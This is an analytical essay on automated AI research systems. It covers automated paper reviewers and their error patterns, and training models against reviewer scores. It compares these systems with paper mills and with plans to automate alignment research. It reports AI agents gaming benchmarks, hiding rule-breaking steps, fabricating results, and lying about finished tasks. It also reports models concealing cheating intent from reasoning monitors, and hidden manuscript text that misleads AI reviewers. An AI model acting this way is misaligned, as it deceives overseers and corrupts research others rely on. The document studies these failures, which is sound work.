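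Submitting papers to real conferences is slow and takes up reviewers' time, so developers mostly use automated reviewers. Sakana's reviewer follows the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. It writes five separate reviews of a paper, each with scores, strengths and weaknesses. It then acts as a senior editor, reading all five and deciding whether to accept the paper.

Yamada and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and on others from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training. ICLR publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. The team had no second human decision on those papers, so it used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment for comparison. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing gives about 50 percent.

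| Who decides | Balanced accuracy (%) | Rejected papers it accepts (%) | Accepted papers it rejects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66 | 17 | 52 |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017-2024 | 69 | 45 | 17 |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66 | 52 | 17 |

On this basis the team calls its reviewer comparable to humans. The two have similar averages but make opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected half the papers that the other committee had accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted half the papers that ICLR had rejected. If the automated reviewer judged 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, which accepted 32 percent, it would accept 27 of the 32 successful papers and 35 of the 68 others. More than half of its acceptances would be papers that the conference rejected.

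The automated reviewer passes about half of the papers that fall below the standard. An author with one paper might prefer this kind of mistake, but it is a serious weakness in a system that generates hundreds of papers. The two sets of human decisions also come from different conferences, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge, so small differences in the table mean little.

Sakana had already made a similar claim for its earlier reviewer. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reported a balanced accuracy of 65 percent on 500 ICLR papers from 2022 and called this human-level. Beel and colleagues then tested the reviewer in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025). The reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers that the system had written for them. They also gave it ten papers written by people, five that human reviewers had accepted and five that they had rejected. It accepted only one, which the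 human reviewers had rejected. Beel and colleagues count four accepted papers among its nine rejections, but their own description implies that it rejected all five.

Ten papers are too few to measure accuracy, but they are enough to distinguish a reviewer that rejects nearly everything from one that accepts half of what a conference turned down. An automated reviewer's strictness seems to depend heavily on the underlying model and its settings, so a score of 6 from one reviewer may mean something different from a 6 from another. Beel and colleagues also found the reviews well structured but shallow. Researchers have found that generated papers and text hidden in a manuscript can mislead automated reviewers.

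### Revising and selecting by score

Some systems use an automated reviewer's verdict while they work. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes one that revises a paper up to five times. An automated reviewer comments on the current version, the system rewrites the paper in response, and a fresh review scores the new version and guides the next revision. In one version of the experiment, the first revision instead responds to human reviews from a conference. The researchers withhold some reviews and scores from the system for evaluation.

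They checked the automated reviewer first, because a reviewer that rewards the wrong changes would make every revision worse. It agreed with the venue's decision on 76.2 percent of papers. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.571 with the average human rating, where 1 means the two rank the papers in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. With a different underlying model, the figures fell to 67.2 percent and 0.48.

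FARS, a system from the company Analemma, uses an automated reviewer at the proposal stage to decide which ideas become papers. One agent, a language model that can use tools and act over many steps, searches papers and code for gaps in the literature and drafts proposals. Another argues against weak ideas. An evaluation agent then accepts each proposal, rejects it or sends it back with comments. Other agents plan and run the experiments for accepted proposals and write the papers. If draft proposals keep failing evaluation, the system uses the best one available, so a proposal can go ahead without approval.

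*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 417-hour public run of an automated research system, which produced 166 papers at a total cost of about 186,000 dollars, or roughly 1,120 dollars each. The team published every paper, along with the code and logs, and recruited volunteers to review them. Fifty-five volunteers wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers, scoring them on ICLR's scale, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. The team also ran the papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public automated reviewer.

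| | Automated reviewer | Human volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a score | 165 | 140 |
| Average score (out of 10) | 5.00 | 3.23 |
| Papers averaging 6 or more (%) | 1.8 | 11.4 |

The automated reviewer was more lenient than the volunteers on average, as Tang and colleagues conclude, but not at the threshold of 6. Of the 16 papers that reached 6 with the volunteers, 14 had only one reviewer. Among the 95 papers with two or more reviewers, only two (2.1 percent) reached it, which is close to the automated figure. The difference is in the weak papers, where about half of the human reviews gave a 0 or a 2, while the automated reviewer must have placed most papers close to 5. A developer who saw only the automated scores would think that most of the papers needed a little more work.

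The volunteers could also compare each paper with its code and raw results. They recorded integrity violations in 39 of the 140 papers, including invented results, references to papers that don't exist and methods that the code did not contain. They reported a violation in 43.5 percent of the reviews that gave a 0 and 2 percent of those that gave a 6. An automated reviewer that sees only the text cannot discover that a number in a table is missing from the logs.

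The reviewers were volunteers who chose which papers to review, not an independent conference committee. Three-quarters of the reviews came from people who had used a language model, mostly to polish or summarize. Even so, this is better evidence than three hand-picked papers, because it includes the weak papers.

Tang's team posted a few of the papers to arXiv after people had checked their facts and citations. The team based these precautions partly on Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi's 2025 study of plagiarism in AI-generated research. A system that has read the literature can restate someone else's method in new words, and plagiarism software and automated reviewers may both fail to detect the copying.

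### Training against an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer can choose between finished drafts, and its scores can also train the model that writes them, as in *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The reviewing model, CycleReviewer, learned from 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, together with their reviews and scores. The writing model, CycleResearcher, learned from 12,696 papers accepted by leading machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2024.

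The training then runs in a loop:

1. The team gives CycleResearcher the reference list of a recent preprint, and the model writes three different papers from it. The team collected 4,152 such lists and used a third of them in each round.
2. CycleReviewer simulates several referees for each paper and averages their scores.
3. The paper with the highest score becomes the preferred example, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected example.
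4. Training makes CycleResearcher more likely to write text like the preferred paper and less likely to write text like the rejected one.
5. The updated model writes new papers for the next round.

Step 4 uses SimPO. Each paper gets a value r, which is a constant β times the average log probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the paper. Training minimizes −log σ(r₁ − r₂ − γ), where r₁ belongs to the preferred paper and r₂ to the rejected one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ is the margin by which r₁ should exceed r₂.

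Suppose β is 10, γ is 1, and the averages are −1.0 for the preferred paper and −1.2 for the rejected one. Then r₁ − r₂ is 2, and the loss is −log σ(2 − 1), or 0.31. If the model instead finds the rejected paper more probable by the same amount, the loss is −log σ(−2 − 1), or 3.05, so training corrects the model much more strongly. The formula uses CycleReviewer's scores only to decide which paper is preferred. A pair scored 5.3 and 5.2 therefore counts as much as a pair scored 7 and 3, even though a difference of 0.1 may be noise. The team added a term that rewards the model for reproducing good text, because without it the papers became repetitive and full of errors.

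CycleResearcher ran no experiments during this training. To save time, Weng and colleagues required it to make up the results. They disclose this in the paper and warn that they do not advocate using language models to write papers. The reward depended entirely on CycleReviewer's judgment of the text, so a true result could not earn more than an invented one. The team intended to have other models run the real experiments later, but the training would still have taught CycleResearcher which results reviewers favor.

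Training raised the average score CycleReviewer gave the model's papers from 5.12 to 5.36, and the share it would accept from 29.8 to 35.1 percent. Choosing among drafts raised scores much more. When the model wrote 100 papers and the team kept the one CycleReviewer scored highest, the average reached 7.02, compared with 5.69 for papers that conferences had actually accepted.

The team then asked three specialists in language processing to read ten of these best-of-100 papers and ten by the AI Scientist, without saying who had written them.

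| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at conferences | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| Preprints (left), ICLR 2024 submissions (right) | 5.24 | 5.5 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 drafts | 7.02 | 4.8 |

The two columns come from different samples, so the exact gaps are unreliable. But CycleReviewer scored the chosen drafts more than a point higher than accepted papers, while people scored them well below the average submission. On ordinary ICLR submissions, CycleReviewer matched the conference's decision 74.2 percent of the time, nearly as often as a single human reviewer (75.4 percent).

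Selection alone can produce such a gap, a form of Goodhart's law that doesn't require anyone to cheat. An automated reviewer's score reflects both a paper's quality and the reviewer's errors, so the highest-scoring of 100 papers tends to be both better than average and overrated. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The winning paper's quality would be about 1.4 standard deviations above average if the correlation between scores and quality is 0.57, as it was for the AppliedScientist reviewer. Choosing the best draft therefore improves the papers, but by little more than half as much as the scores suggest. Training against the same scores may widen the gap further, since the model can learn what the reviewer overrates. Weng and colleagues didn't test this separately, because the specialists read only papers from the trained model.

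### Papers graded by the original researchers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI agents without relying on busy referees or automated ones. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, then asked members of the teams that wrote them to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model for tables no longer resemble its training data. The answers weren't online, so the agents could not look them up.

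Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and web access. The researchers chose budgets they thought sufficient for the question. The agents could also send drafts to an automated referee and three outside reviewing tools, so they had the same kind of feedback as AppliedScientist.

The human graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called the experiments and choices of method “bizarre, and hard to understand”. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other, objected that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after trying only a few. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' early ideas resembled their own. The agents also did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken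 computing environments, which most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected.

The agents misjudged what their experiments showed. They dropped ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on one after five hours. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

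The automated reviews did not fix this, although they contained many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. The agents' own referee never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither went back to look for a better idea. When the Stanford reviewing tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, they gave the recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The automated referee typically gave a "weak reject", which was more favorable than the human graders' verdict and may have made the papers look closer to acceptance than they were.

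Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the reviews, because a reviewer that could reliably recognize good research would be a useful reward for training. But their test can't show that this reviewer is reliable, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. The agents started with marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. This is a point in favour of systems that run real experiments and keep records, at least when nobody has trained them to raise a reviewer's score.

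Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the logs and reviews so others could check their interpretation, except for agent material from the study that was not yet public. To see whether the software around the model caused the failures, they repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own coding environment, and most of the same failures appeared. They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, because Anthropic had restricted it on this kind of research. They plan to test newer models next, and the result for Opus 4.8 may not hold for those models.

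### Checking claims before review

Automated referees that see only the text missed much of what the FARS volunteers found in the code. A system can make such checks itself while it writes. *Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which runs inside an ordinary coding assistant, fixes the datasets, comparisons, measurements and result tables before any experiment runs, and leaves the table cells empty. A number may enter the paper only if the system can trace it to a log or output file. After the experiments, the system keeps, weakens or removes each claim according to the results.

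Ordinary programs, called gates, check questions that have definite answers, such as whether a reference exists or whether a number is backed by data. The model then reviews its own edits. Finally, the paper goes through several separate critical reviews, each from a different angle. Each objection must quote the passage it concerns, and the system discards any objection it can refute.

Qian and colleagues planted 36 unsupported claims in the source material and counted how many the system detected with each set of checks.

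| Checks in use | Planted claims detected (of 36) | Share (%) | Extra cost per paper (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the paper written in one pass | 5 | 14 | |
| Gates | 25 | 69 | 5.3 |
| Gates and self-review | 29 | 81 | 0.6 |
| Gates, self-review and attacking reviews | 33 | 92 | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the gates, which also cost the most. Each later step detected four more claims, but with only 36 claims, a difference of that size could be due to chance. The full system costs about 8 dollars a paper. 99.5 percent of its references existed, compared with 81 percent in papers written in one pass and 97.8 percent in a sample of human-written preprints.

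The developers ran this test themselves on claims they had chosen, and fabrications that a model produces on its own may be harder to notice. The checks also raise false alarms. Independent raters confirmed 42 of 57 objections from the attacking reviews, or 74 percent, so about a quarter of the objections may have led the system to revise a sound passage.

If the results repeatedly fail to support the original idea, the system can change the method or the analysis and try again, up to seven times. After that it writes a failure report and starts over with a new idea. This is more honest than forcing the idea into a paper, but readers still see only the attempts that worked, as with the formulaic papers. As with choosing among survey years, repeated attempts raise the risk of a false positive, and seven attempts at the 5 percent level would have a 30 percent chance of producing at least one.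 Fixing the design in advance reduces this risk for each attempt, but a reader of the finished paper also needs to know how many attempts came before it. The checks also don't assess whether a well-supported claim was worth making. The FARS volunteers criticized weak experiments most often, but their ratings for contribution correlated more closely with the overall score than their ratings for soundness or presentation did.

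### Scoring the result instead of the paper

Some research questions have measurable results, so a system can work on them without a reviewer's opinion. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten bad habits, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Public benchmarks already exist for all ten.

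Five agents, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, work on one habit in parallel. Each reads a shared survey of earlier work and a leaderboard of results so far, and proposes a training method. It writes a short paper about the method before it has any results, and the system freezes that text so that the agent can't adjust the explanation afterwards. Another model checks that the code matches the description and rejects methods that use the benchmarks' own data. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program tests it and posts the score. The agents repeat this process for up to 48 hours.

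The normalized score for one benchmark is (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline), the fraction of the possible improvement over the baseline that the method achieves. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of three to five such fractions, the nth root of their product. With fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. If one fraction is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so an agent cannot do well by solving only the easy benchmarks. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

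The team hid one benchmark for each habit from the agents. On all ten habits, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the team picked for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains didn't carry over when the agents had only one benchmark to improve.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the habits. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas and each of the agents' figures was the best of about 150 attempts. The results do show that agents can find useful methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the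 team paid people.

The agents sometimes tried to cheat here too, and the team detected and excluded 2.4 percent of the 1,601 runs, or about 38, for this reason. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation raised its score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules. The exclusions cover only the cheating that the monitors noticed, but a hidden benchmark gives some protection against the rest, because a method that only imitates the visible tests should do badly on it.

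This approach needs a problem that already has several good tests, which neither of Kirgis's questions had. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the research needed to make AI systems safe is similarly hard to check, and that automated work on it could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The danger is that developers would trust a system because of incorrect research.

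## What paper mills predict about automated research, and where the comparison fails

Several writers have linked automated research to paper mills. *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, a blog post, estimates that mass-produced studies of some datasets now outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one, and suggests that mills wrote many of them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) lists AI-written peer reviews, Sakana's AI Scientist and mills that use generative AI as evidence of pollution in the scientific record. Sakana's own team warns in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that automated paper writing could overwhelm peer review and inflate research credentials.

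Supporters of automated research choose a grander precedent than paper mills. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, compares the work with the first scientific revolution in its article on *The AI Scientist*. It expects that many copies of such a system, running in parallel, could explore research directions that would take human communities decades.

Outright rejections of the comparison are harder to find. The closest is a claim about *Project APE*, Social Catalyst Lab's system for writing economics papers from public data. According to its description, the system never simulates or fabricates data, and no model judges its own work.

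The history of paper mills suggests five predictions about systems that developers select, train or judge by whether their output is accepted. Experiments with AI models support three of them, at least in narrow settings. No experiment has directly tested the other two, and none so far contradicts any of the five.

### Output gathers where a template passes (untested)

Paper mills favoured gene knockdowns and noncoding RNAs, where one study design yields thousands of new titles. An automated system rewarded for acceptance should drift towards such subjects too.

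Automated reviewers may well encourage this. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models paid more attention to technical validity and less to novelty than human experts did. It also cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human assessors were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. A system that learned from such a reviewer would gain little by trying something new.

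A direct test would let a system choose its own subjects, train it on acceptance, and compare its choices before and after training. CycleResearcher comes close, but its developers fixed the subject of each paper by giving the model a reference list. Kirgis's agents abandoned ambitious ideas early, although nobody had trained them to please a referee, so some of the caution may already be in the model before such training. The many single-predictor NHANES papers are evidence of what people do with a template, and their number began growing before ChatGPT.

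### A known warning sign disappears (supported)

After sleuths began searching for tortured phrases, fewer papers contained them, but nobody could tell whether mills or publishers had caused the decline. In an AI experiment, researchers can observe both the warning sign and the conduct behind it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes one such experiment in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Baker and colleagues worked with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning sometimes revealed an intention to cheat on the task. When the researchers trained the models not to express such intentions, the models hid them and went on cheating.

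This experiment tested reasoning rather than scientific papers, but publishers have the same worry. The journals testing the cancer-paper classifier don't tell authors when it flags their papers, so that mills can't learn which templates to drop. A developer who uses a detector's score in training gives the model that information thousands of times.

### Effort moves from the paper to the reviewer (supported)

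Moon and Chen supplied their own reviewers, and paper mills later gained control of guest editors. A system facing an automated reviewer can exploit whatever that reviewer overlooks, even though it has no editor to bribe.

Liu and colleagues describe BadScientist, a test in which agents wrote papers without running any experiments. The most lenient automated review system accepted up to 82 percent of them. Some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. In another study, rewording a paper without changing its content changed its score. Human authors have tried cruder methods. *When AI reviews science* (2026) cites news reports of scientists hiding messages to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

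*BadScientist* used agents built to deceive, so the 82 percent shows how weak the reviewers were, not how often a system would exploit them unasked. Coding tests are better evidence of how often that would happen. In these tests, a program does the reviewer's job, and a model can either solve the problem or trick the program. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* collects developers' own figures for impossible tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of samples.

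Cheating seems much rarer when honest work can succeed. Chen and colleagues excluded only 2.4 percent of their agents' runs for cheating, and Kirgis's team found no sign that its agents had misrepresented results to attract reviewers. The tasks and models differ, so the findings are not strictly comparable. Still, the pattern resembles the market for authorship slots, where many buyers are doctors with no time to do research.

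### Fakes show in batches, not singly (untested)

Bik and her colleagues identified the tadpole paper mill by comparing 400 of its papers, whereas a reviewer with only one of them saw just an unusually clean blot. Papers from one automated system should also resemble one another, because the same model wrote them all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that shared weights, training data and training methods will make the errors of AI researchers more alike than those of human researchers.

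It is less certain whether anyone would notice. A mill reuses images because new ones cost money, but a language model can write new sentences and draw new figures for every paper at almost no cost. It may instead repeat methodological habits or blind spots, which no image search will find. Kirgis's team saw most of the same failures after switching from Claude to GPT-5.6 Sol, which hints that models from different companies share some blind spots.

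The 166 papers from the FARS run would suit a proper test of whether readers find more faults by judging papers in sets or one at a time, since the papers' code and logs are public. Researchers could assign one group of readers to each method and compare how many faults each group found.

### Volume outruns correction (supported)

The number of suspected mill papers has doubled about twice as fast as the number of retractions, and Richardson and his colleagues expect journals to retract only a quarter of the suspected papers. Automated systems could widen the gap because they write papers cheaply. *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025), which reports an independent rerun of Sakana's first system, puts the cost at about $9 a paper.

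Reviewing papers is much more expensive than generating them. Liu and colleagues report that the ICLR conference received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and 76,139 reviews, just under four per paper. If each review takes three hours, the total is about 228,000 hours, or 114 years of full-time work. Generating the same number of papers at 9 dollars each would cost about 176,000 dollars. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21 percent of the reviews for a major AI conference.

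The evidence on correction comes from papers that people wrote with language models. When Zhao's team tracked preprints through to journal publication, 85 percent of the invented references were still there after review. Few papers by fully automated systems have been through journals yet, so nobody knows how quickly journals would correct them.

Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how an overloaded review system could get stuck. In the model, x is the share of authors who aim for acceptance instead of exploring, and y is the share of reviews that rely on superficial signals of merit instead of careful checking. Aiming for acceptance benefits authors more than exploring when α + βy is positive. Superficial reviewing benefits reviewers more than careful reviewing when γ + κx is positive.

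Suppose α is −2 and β is 5. Authors then benefit more from aiming for acceptance than from exploration once more than 40 percent of reviews are superficial, because −2 + 5 × 0.4 = 0. If γ is −3 and κ is 5, reviewers benefit more from superficial reviews than from careful ones once more than 60 percent of authors aim for acceptance. A field below both thresholds settles into exploration and careful review, while a field above both settles into aiming for acceptance and superficial review, where no author or reviewer gains by changing alone.

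If a new tool makes acceptance-oriented papers easier to produce, α might rise to −1, which would lower the first threshold from 40 to 20 percent. In a field where 30 percent of reviews are superficial, aiming for acceptance would then become the better choice. The outcome would depend on whether authors or reviewers change their habits faster. These numbers are invented, and Liu and colleagues describe the model as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any conference.

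### An example with made-up numbers

A rise in submissions can damage a literature even if reviewers get no worse at judging them. Suppose a venue receives 1,000 sound papers and some empty ones, which add nothing to knowledge whether or not their data are real. It accepts 25 percent of the sound papers and 5 percent of the empty ones.

| Empty papers submitted | Empty papers accepted | Sound papers accepted | Empty share of accepted papers (%) |
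|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 250 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 250 | 50 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. To get the empty share back down to 2 percent with 5,000 empty submissions, they would have to accept only one in 1,000 of them, one-fiftieth of their previous rate, while accepting sound papers at the same rate as before. If the venue had room for only 250 papers and chose at random among the 500 that passed, it would also turn away half of the sound ones.

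Rejected papers can also be submitted elsewhere. If an empty paper has an independent 5 percent chance of acceptance at each of ten such venues, it has about a 40 percent chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). At that rate, about 2,000 of the 5,000 empty papers would eventually be published.

If all ten venues used the same automated reviewer, their decisions would not be independent. A paper that failed at the first venue would probably fail at the rest, so resubmitting it unchanged would be pointless. But a system that learned to satisfy that reviewer would satisfy all ten venues.

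### Why the precedent may be strong

Mills get little feedback. They submit a paper, wait weeks or months and learn whether the journal accepted it, perhaps with a few comments. Once a paper is good enough to be accepted, they have no reason to improve it. A model trained with a reviewer's score as its reward is pushed to improve much more steadily. In each round of its training, CycleResearcher wrote about 4,150 papers, and the automated reviewer scored all of them. The model learned from comparing pairs of papers, even when both were already good enough to publish. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how training against a judge is likely to remove the mistakes that the judge notices and leave the others.

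The damage this does depends on how well the judge can tell good papers from bad ones. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* compared the Stanford Agentic Reviewer with human reviewers on papers that a conference had accepted or rejected. The human reviewers gave the accepted papers 6.54 on average and the rejected ones 5.02, a gap of 1.52 points. The automated reviewer gave them 5.59 and 5.34, a gap of 0.25. With a gap that small, a writer may gain more from phrasing the reviewer happens to like than from better research.

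Even so, the pressure has had little effect so far. Training raised CycleResearcher's average score by about a quarter of a point, far less than choosing the best of 100 drafts did. Developers can also replace a bad reward, as Chen and colleagues did when they scored measured results and hid one benchmark, but no one can change what thousands of hospitals and universities count. The argument is therefore strongest for systems trained on a reviewer's opinion and much weaker for those trained on measurable results.

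The other reason to take the precedent seriously is that a company can use automated research without publishing it. Most known mill papers came to light because outsiders could read them and compare them with others. If a company's agents write a misleading internal report on how to train its next model, outside investigators like Bik and Wise won't see it.

The company has records that sleuths lack, and these make faults much easier to find. Liu and colleagues cite an audit by Luo and colleagues that checked two research systems for faults such as test data leaking into training, misused measures and results picked after the fact. Auditors were right 53.7 percent of the time with only the manuscript, and 81.5 percent of the time with the files from the research process. Hindawi's reviewer records similarly exposed many papers that the sleuths had missed.

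But Hindawi had records of suspiciously fast special issues for two years before its staff investigated, and in the meantime every accepted paper could bring in a fee. Records only help if somebody inside has a reason to read them, and at Hindawi outsiders had more reason to do so than staff did. The secrecy argument is harder to answer than the one about training, because a company can fix a bad reward on its own but can't provide outside scrutiny of itself.

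### Why the precedent may be weak

The most obvious difference is that many mills invent their results, while an automated system can run the experiment. But it doesn't always report the results correctly. When Beel's team tested Sakana's first system, coding errors stopped five of the twelve proposed experiments, and four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Liu and colleagues report that in a later benchmark, which tested AI systems in situations that encouraged cutting corners, 34.2 percent of 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output.

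Newer agents seem better at catching false results. In the Kirgis experiment, the main agent caught all five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result. So fabrication may become rare, at least when nobody trains the agents to raise a reviewer's score.

Empty papers would remain, because a cheap real experiment can still produce one. Finance researchers demonstrated this deliberately. They searched data for signals that seem to predict stock returns and kept the 95 that survived all their statistical filters. According to Penn State, they then had Claude Opus 4.1 write four papers about each signal, 380 in total, each explaining the same result with a different hypothesis. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, one version explained the signal by investors' slow reaction to news, another by companies' production, and a third by consumption. For the fourth, the model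 was free to choose the explanation.

The data and the calculations were real, but the result was the same whichever theory the model wrote around it, so it was not evidence for one theory over the other three. Someone who read only one of the four papers would see a hypothesis and a test that confirmed it, but someone who read all four would see that the model wrote the hypotheses after it had the result.

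The formulaic health papers are uninformative for a different reason, which is that many of their results are probably coincidences. In both cases, part of the problem is that the experiments take little time. A researcher who needs a year for each experiment has to think about which one is worth doing, but if each takes an hour, it is easier to run them all and write up whatever works.

Another difference is that anyone with the code can rerun a computer experiment, whereas nobody can rerun a western blot from a picture. Rerunning exposes invented numbers but is less help with the other faults. If test data have leaked into training, rerunning the code will leak them again and give the same inflated score. *AI Scientist in Practice* found that the successful experiments often changed less than 1 percent of the characters in the code between attempts. Rerunning one of those would only confirm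 a trivial result.

Somebody also has to rerun the experiments. Checking a gene sequence with BLAST takes a few minutes, yet journals still published hundreds of papers with wrong sequences. A conference could rerun computer experiments automatically, but this would be harder for experiments with cells. Spark-to-Paper already runs a similar check on its own numbers.

Developers also want true results, while mills don't care whether their results are true. A company that uses automated research to improve its own products loses money when the research is wrong. Some developers have acted accordingly, such as the FARS team, which published all its weak papers along with the good ones.

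But hospitals also wanted competent doctors. They rewarded papers, so they got doctors with papers. A model's behavior likewise depends more on what its training rewards than on what its developer wants. Weng's team wanted real experiments eventually, but CycleResearcher's reward didn't depend on whether a result was true.

Developers are also not the only people who will use these systems. A doctor who needs two papers for promotion might gladly use one that costs 9 dollars, when the median asking price for a first-author slot is 788 dollars. The products differ somewhat, because the slot usually comes with help in getting the paper accepted. But the comparison with mills applies almost literally to this customer, because the system would be doing the mill's writing.

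### Research on making AI safe

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. According to *Training AI to do alignment research*, many AI companies' main plan for safety research is to automate it. Whether paper mills are a useful precedent for this plan depends on how well people can check the results.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, a clear measure shows whether a method helped, as in Chen's attempts to train bad habits out of small models. Normal science has no single number, but experiments constrain what researchers can plausibly claim. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or a plan for handling systems that don't exist yet, people can only evaluate a claim by thinking and arguing about it.

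Carlsmith considers experimental alignment research about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, and quicker because it runs on computers. He trusts these sciences because they have made clear progress that experts agree on. Paper mills are a reason for some caution, since they did much of their damage in biology, where an estimated 7 to 10 percent of cancer papers come from them. Biology has still progressed. A science can do well over decades while many of its recent papers are worthless, but a company that has to decide this month whether to release a model needs the recent papers to be right.

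The precedent is strongest for conceptual research, where a reader's approval is the only test, as the editor's decision was in the mill's contract. Carlsmith also worries most about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of settling its questions. He notes that current AI systems are already fairly good at philosophy, so they may turn out to be better at conceptual research than people are at judging it.

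John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that outsourcing alignment research to an AI can succeed. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares the people who would commission it to an ignorant client who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. The client can't tell a good expert from a bad one and doesn't notice when the work has failed, so trial and error doesn't help.

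*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that the most likely route to disaster is "slop", work that looks fine at first glance. A company asks its AI how to make a much more capable system safe, gets a plausible answer that nobody can test without building the system, and builds it. Nobody in this scenario intends to deceive anyone, so the objection that paper mills are dishonest and AI systems need not be doesn't apply. An honest mistake that passes review does as much harm as a fraud that passes.

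In a review of the 2023 essay, another researcher replied that checking an idea is easier than inventing it, so even people who couldn't do the research might benefit from it. The reviewer added that if checking were mostly not easier, even someone who had solved the problem couldn't convince anybody.

The history of mills suggests that this reply is right but incomplete, because an easy check doesn't help if nobody runs it, as happened with the wrong gene sequences. Also, checking may take less work than inventing when people do both, but automated systems reduce the work of producing an idea much more than the work of checking it.

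In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader pointed out that a person can usually confirm a gap that an AI reports in an argument, but has nothing to confirm when the AI reports that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith proposes judging the process as well as the product. People trust a colleague's work partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right. Reviewers extended the same trust to strangers, and mills took advantage of it. But judging the process also caught mills. Hindawi's staff started by looking at who had reviewed a paper and how fast, without having to decide whether its science was true. For AI systems, Carlsmith suggests studying how their behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, and looking inside the models for signs of deception. He acknowledges that a system trying to deceive its developers could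 distort both kinds of evidence.

Volume makes this harder, because conclusions about safety will probably rest on many papers. Suppose ten papers suggest that a new model is safe, each with a one in five chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all ten are wrong about once in ten million cases. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a one in ten chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least one in ten. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a similar example, in which all ten papers assume the same theory of how a model comes to behave as it does. Sleuths could trace mill papers to a common source through a shared picture, but readers may not notice a shared assumption, especially if they hold it too.

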